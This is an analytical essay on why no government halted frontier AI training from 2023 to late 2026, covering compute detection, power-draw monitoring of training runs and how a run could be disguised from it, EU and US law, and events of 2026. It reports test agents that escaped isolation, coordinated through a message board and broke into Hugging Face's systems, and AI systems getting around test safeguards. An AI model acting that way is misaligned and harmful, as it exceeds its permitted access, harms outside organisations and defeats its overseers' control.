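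Finding the chips already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but found the buildings that housed only 15 per cent. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with subpoena power would do better. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips.

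GPT-4's cluster probably drew about 20 megawatts, if each A100 and its share of the server used around 800 watts, so a satellite search would have found a similar one. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be right at the edge of what satellites can reliably spot, but as the table shows, it could match GPT-4's training compute in a little over two months. A company would still have to buy several hundred million dollars' worth of chips without leaving a record, which is why chip tracking matters more than satellites. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the necessary compute falls, the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), such a search could go as far as inspecting aluminium smelters to make sure nobody had turned them into data centres.

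Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they have to tell forbidden training from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose doing this from outside with an electricity meter. In most large training runs the chips repeat the same cycle of work together, so the power draw of the whole building pulses. Their software follows that pulse even as its rhythm drifts. In simulations it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

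Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising a run. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle was effective. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model.

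These results are good, but they come from simulated power data, and the software only had to distinguish training from ordinary use of a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power data alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Inspectors could also check network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which they would record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that data.

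None of this equipment was in place in 2023. A moratorium that year would have relied on sworn statements, subpoenas, cloud companies' records and the chance that one of the many people involved in a large training run would report it. That might well have been enough to make a few well-known American companies comply for six months, but it would not have stopped a foreign government, or kept a determined company in compliance for a decade.

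### How it would end

Villasenor predicted that as the six months ran out, some people would demand an extension, others would want the moratorium lifted, and others would propose new rules. In the meantime, companies would be unable to plan hiring or research.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, worried later in 2023 that governments would keep extending a moratorium. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would legally hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He cited Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident and eventually phased out nuclear power. He expected an AI moratorium to be extended too, because nobody could prove a new system safe, particularly one that might conceal its intentions. Chips and better algorithms would also accumulate during the halt, so lifting it would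 cause a sudden jump in capabilities, and governments would grow more reluctant to lift it the longer they waited. Since training would keep getting cheaper, Barnett feared that a halt lasting decades would require something like a global police state.

Anthony Aguirre of FLI has defended an open-ended halt, which would end only when developers have shown outsiders that it is safe to continue. He thinks nobody should presume that this will happen soon, or at all. He distrusts a company that stops "until" it considers its own safeguards adequate, because the competition that made it hurry will also push it to restart.

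Barnett and Aguirre agree that nobody could have demonstrated safety within six months. Barnett treats this as a reason not to start a halt that has no natural end, while Aguirre treats it as a reason not to resume training. Which of them is right depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Barnett thought the arguments for expecting one were too abstract to justify such strong measures, though he granted that a police state would be better than an imminent catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a different Barnett) and Scher, describes extinction as likely on the current course and accepts that a halt might last for decades.

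NIH lifted its pause on gain-of-function research once officials had a procedure for reviewing risky experiments, without waiting for proof that the experiments were safe. Reaching that point still took three years. A moratorium on AI training could end on similar terms, a compromise that neither the letter's supporters nor its critics proposed.

### The powers governments created

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a US rule on training. Its requirement to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP relied on the section of the Defense Production Act that lets the president collect information from industry. According to LawAI, the government had mostly used that section for one-off surveys, so continuous reporting already stretched that authority. The order also covered computing clusters with a top speed above 10^20 operations a second, a threshold just above the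 combined top speed of the 100,000 H100s in the table. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have barred developers from starting a run above 10^26 FLOP until they had built in a way to shut the model down, but the governor vetoed it.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is still in force, and GPT-4 would probably exceed it. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which can happen before training ends. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order corrective measures (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU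 can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The office is also small for the job, with only 36 staff in its evaluation unit when the powers took effect (Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

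None of these powers lets the Commission forbid a training run. It could perhaps require a developer to reduce risks in ways that affect how it trains a model, but its power to restrict, withdraw or recall applies only to models on the market. A developer that crossed the EU's threshold and kept the finished model out of Europe could immediately start a larger run. The law is weaker still outside the EU. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven.

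## Why no government stopped training, even in 2026

The American president lacked the legal power to order a moratorium alone in 2023, but that does not explain why Congress never passed a law granting it. There are five common explanations: officials did not think the danger was near, they preferred regulation already under way, they feared losing ground to rivals, the AI companies resisted, and the public did not press for a halt. Several of these conditions changed in 2026, so if one of them had been the main obstacle, some government should have acted then.

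### Five explanations

Officials who hold back because a danger seems remote should become more willing to act once something alarming happens. Few officials gave remoteness as their reason in 2023, and by November twenty-eight governments had signed the Bletchley declaration. The claim that officials saw no urgency comes mainly from people who were trying to persuade them, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalled that AI resembled "the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency" to anyone who judged it by what it could do at the time, and that most policymakers saw no reason to abandon laissez-faire. He testified to the Senate in 2023, so he knew the people he was describing, but his account also gives his own company an excuse for having asked for so little.

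Amodei has since given a different reason for refusing a halt in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argued that the models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone significantly, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious objection to FLI's timing, though no official who answered the letter is on record as making it.

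Officials most often pointed to regulation already under way. The White House cited its Blueprint, British ministers cited their white paper, and UNESCO cited its Recommendation. If this was the real reason, governments with no such rules in preparation should have been more open to a moratorium. But it is also the easiest reason to give, because it lets officials decline a request without arguing against it. Several of the texts they cited were also not binding.

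If fear of rivals kept governments from stopping, the countries with the leading companies would be the most reluctant to stop, and would consider it only if their competitors stopped too. Senator Blumenthal said in 2023 that adversaries were moving ahead, and Eric Schmidt warned that a pause would benefit China. The White House and British ministers did not mention rivalry in their replies, so commentators who thought it was decisive were inferring a motive.

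FLI replied that six months was too short for a rival to catch up. That is reasonable for a halt that lasts only six months, since a competitor a year behind would still be six months behind at the end. The argument is weaker for the open-ended halt requested in FLI's policy brief, because a government that expected repeated extensions would have had to compare its lead with a halt of several years.

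Company resistance does not seem to have been what stopped governments. Altman objected to a fixed six-month pause, but the leading companies said little about the letter in public, so there is little evidence that they talked governments out of a moratorium. Even when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Congress did not create one.

The last explanation, that the public did not press for a halt, is partly wrong. In 2023, Elsey and Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults for *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They estimated that 51 per cent of the population would support a pause on some kinds of AI development and 25 per cent would oppose it. YouGov polls that worded the question in several ways found 58 to 61 per cent in favour and 19 to 23 per cent against. But supporting a pause in a survey takes little effort, and very few people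 signed the British petition for a global moratorium.

In October 2026, the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found that 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. This does not show that support for a moratorium has grown, because the pollsters asked about speed, not a halt, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want stricter testing. But politicians in both 2023 and 2026 could have proposed a halt without defying public opinion.

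### What happened in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the danger was much harder to call remote. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Perez recounts that about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up a message board and broke out onto the open internet. About 700 of them then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

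The table lists the year's main measures and proposals in order.

| Measure or proposal | Would it halt training? | Who would order the halt | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14,409, early June | No | Nobody | Voluntary review of models before release |
| Export-control directive, 12 June | No, it restricted access to two models | Nobody; the Commerce Department restricted access | Access restored by 1 July |
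| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | No, it asks for tools to slow development later | Nobody yet | 1,386 signatures |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | No, it asks for slower progress | Nobody; companies and governments would coordinate | Rival chief executives support it |
| National leaders' call, 21 September | No, it asks for testing and standards | Nobody | Open to more signatures |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September | Yes, for advanced AI | Congress, by statute | Not passed |
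| White House accord, 29 September | No | Nobody | Voluntary, six companies signed |
| Public Citizen lawsuit, 12 November | Yes, for the most advanced models | A court in San Francisco | Pending |

President Trump's executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that officials cannot use the review to block a launch. The drafters also had training in mind, since, according to Perez, the section on frontier models includes a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models.

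Days later the government showed it could act quickly anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Officials cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, but trained a filter to block it and restored access in stages by 1 July. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest.

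Two weeks after the order, the AI researcher David Krueger argued in *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (2026) that it proved governments could do much more. He is right that Washington was willing to overrule a leading AI company within days and accept the disruption to its customers. But the order is better evidence that a government will interrupt the sale of a model than that it will halt the training of one. Anthropic could keep training a successor, provided it kept foreign staff away from the two restricted models, and the order did not affect any other company or country.

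In July, pressure began to come from AI company employees. So far 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They wrote that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the statement, and stressed that the signatories had not yet asked anyone to pause or slow down. They were asking for the means to enforce a slowdown, which FLI had not specified when it called for a halt.

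Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month, but Congress had enacted no general power to stop AI systems when Perez reviewed the law in October. The administration circulated a draft executive order for a milder measure, an industry body that would regulate the makers of the most advanced models, but the draft stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

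### The companies ask to slow down

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that those countries' governments seek an agreement with China. AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reported that Altman, Musk and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly supported him.

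Amodei's plan looks like the agreement among "key actors" that FLI wanted in 2023, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The first step committed only Anthropic, and he said that some of the coordination in the second would need government support because it was legally difficult. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thought the plan conveniently suited the company that was winning the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent are effective because the government requires them. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission are in a much weaker position.

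The two governments that mattered most, the United States and China, both reacted badly. Trump answered calls for his administration to slow AI development by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. Asked about Amodei's essay, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The essay also urged the United States to keep advanced chips from China, so his answer is poor evidence of how Beijing would treat an offer of equal restraint. He called for all parties to work together on AI but did not offer to slow down.

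Other governments were more receptive. On 21 September, twenty-two leaders and ministers issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the president of the European Commission, but nobody from the United States, China or Britain. They acknowledged that AI systems had recently got around test safeguards and broken into real systems. In response, they wanted mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted, perhaps, an international institution that would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", though they did not say what the states should do then.

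Trump addressed the UN General Assembly the next day and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. FLI was still asking for a halt, but a different one from 2023. In his *Statement* (2026), Aguirre called on every country to stop the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors. He also wanted licences for both development and release. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger FLI fears more directly than a limit on the size of a training run, but it is harder to define and check.

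On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill, the closest proposal yet to the moratorium FLI had requested. It would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was set up and had issued safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans to the department before development and need its approval before public deployment. The bill supplies much of what the 2023 letter left out, including a legal instrument, a responsible agency and a condition for ending the pause. NIH lifted its pause on gain-of-function research on a similar condition.

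Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill did not yet have a number, and Congress has not passed it.

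Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington that week. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later welcomed, but it announced no limit on training. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described self-regulation as Washington's response to the summer's safety failures.

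On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five developers under California's laws against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, citing the companies' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. If they win, a court will impose a halt that neither Congress nor the president was willing to order.

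At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for a law but described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. But he also wrote that the government should be able to block the training of a frontier model that presents an unacceptable risk. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's voluntary steps included a 14-day version of that wait and a six-week delay to a run of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

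Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. The figure comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It still suggests that a moratorium confined to large training runs, as FLI proposed in 2023, would now gain much less time than its length implies.

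### Which explanations survive

No government had ordered a halt to training by 7 December 2026. Public indifference is the weakest of the five explanations, because Americans told pollsters in 2023 that they would support a pause and most of them now think development is too fast. Few voters may care enough to punish politicians for inaction, but the polls do not measure that.

Company resistance explains less about why no government stopped training than it seemed to in 2023. The heads of the leading laboratories asked to slow down, and Trump dismissed even that request. His administration had also been willing to take Anthropic's best models off the market over the company's objections. But none of those companies asked for a moratorium, and Amodei explicitly rejected one, so a government that wanted to stop training would still have to overcome their opposition.

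Disbelief in the danger is not a full explanation either. The twenty-two leaders accepted that the risks were serious and that recent incidents were real, yet they responded by asking for testing. They did not endorse Amodei's forecast of a disaster within a year. Officials may now believe in serious accidents but not in an imminent catastrophe, and that doubt would be enough to make a moratorium look excessive.

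The best explanation for most governments is that they preferred regulation to a halt. This fits the leaders' call and the European Commission, which had just begun to enforce its rules for large models. Rivalry cannot easily explain these governments' restraint, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all based in the United States, which also left other countries with little frontier training to stop. The United States government preferred something weaker than regulation. Trump replaced Biden's reporting rule with a voluntary accord, so he cannot have been waiting for stricter rules to take effect.

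Rivalry with China best explains why the United States didn't stop training, and the president gave it as his reason in 2026. Whether it justifies refusing a halt depends partly on how long the halt would need to last. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and FLI made a similar argument for a six-month pause. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the lead would last. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, but to resume slowly if China insists on racing.

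Amodei and Trump make different versions of the argument from rivalry, and these lead to different policies. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a halt if it were global, verifiable and included China. He thinks the chances are "very low" but "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Better verification and a Chinese offer could satisfy him. Trump has not said that he would stop if China did. He describes AI as a race that the United States is winning, and he rejects the international control that a joint halt would require.
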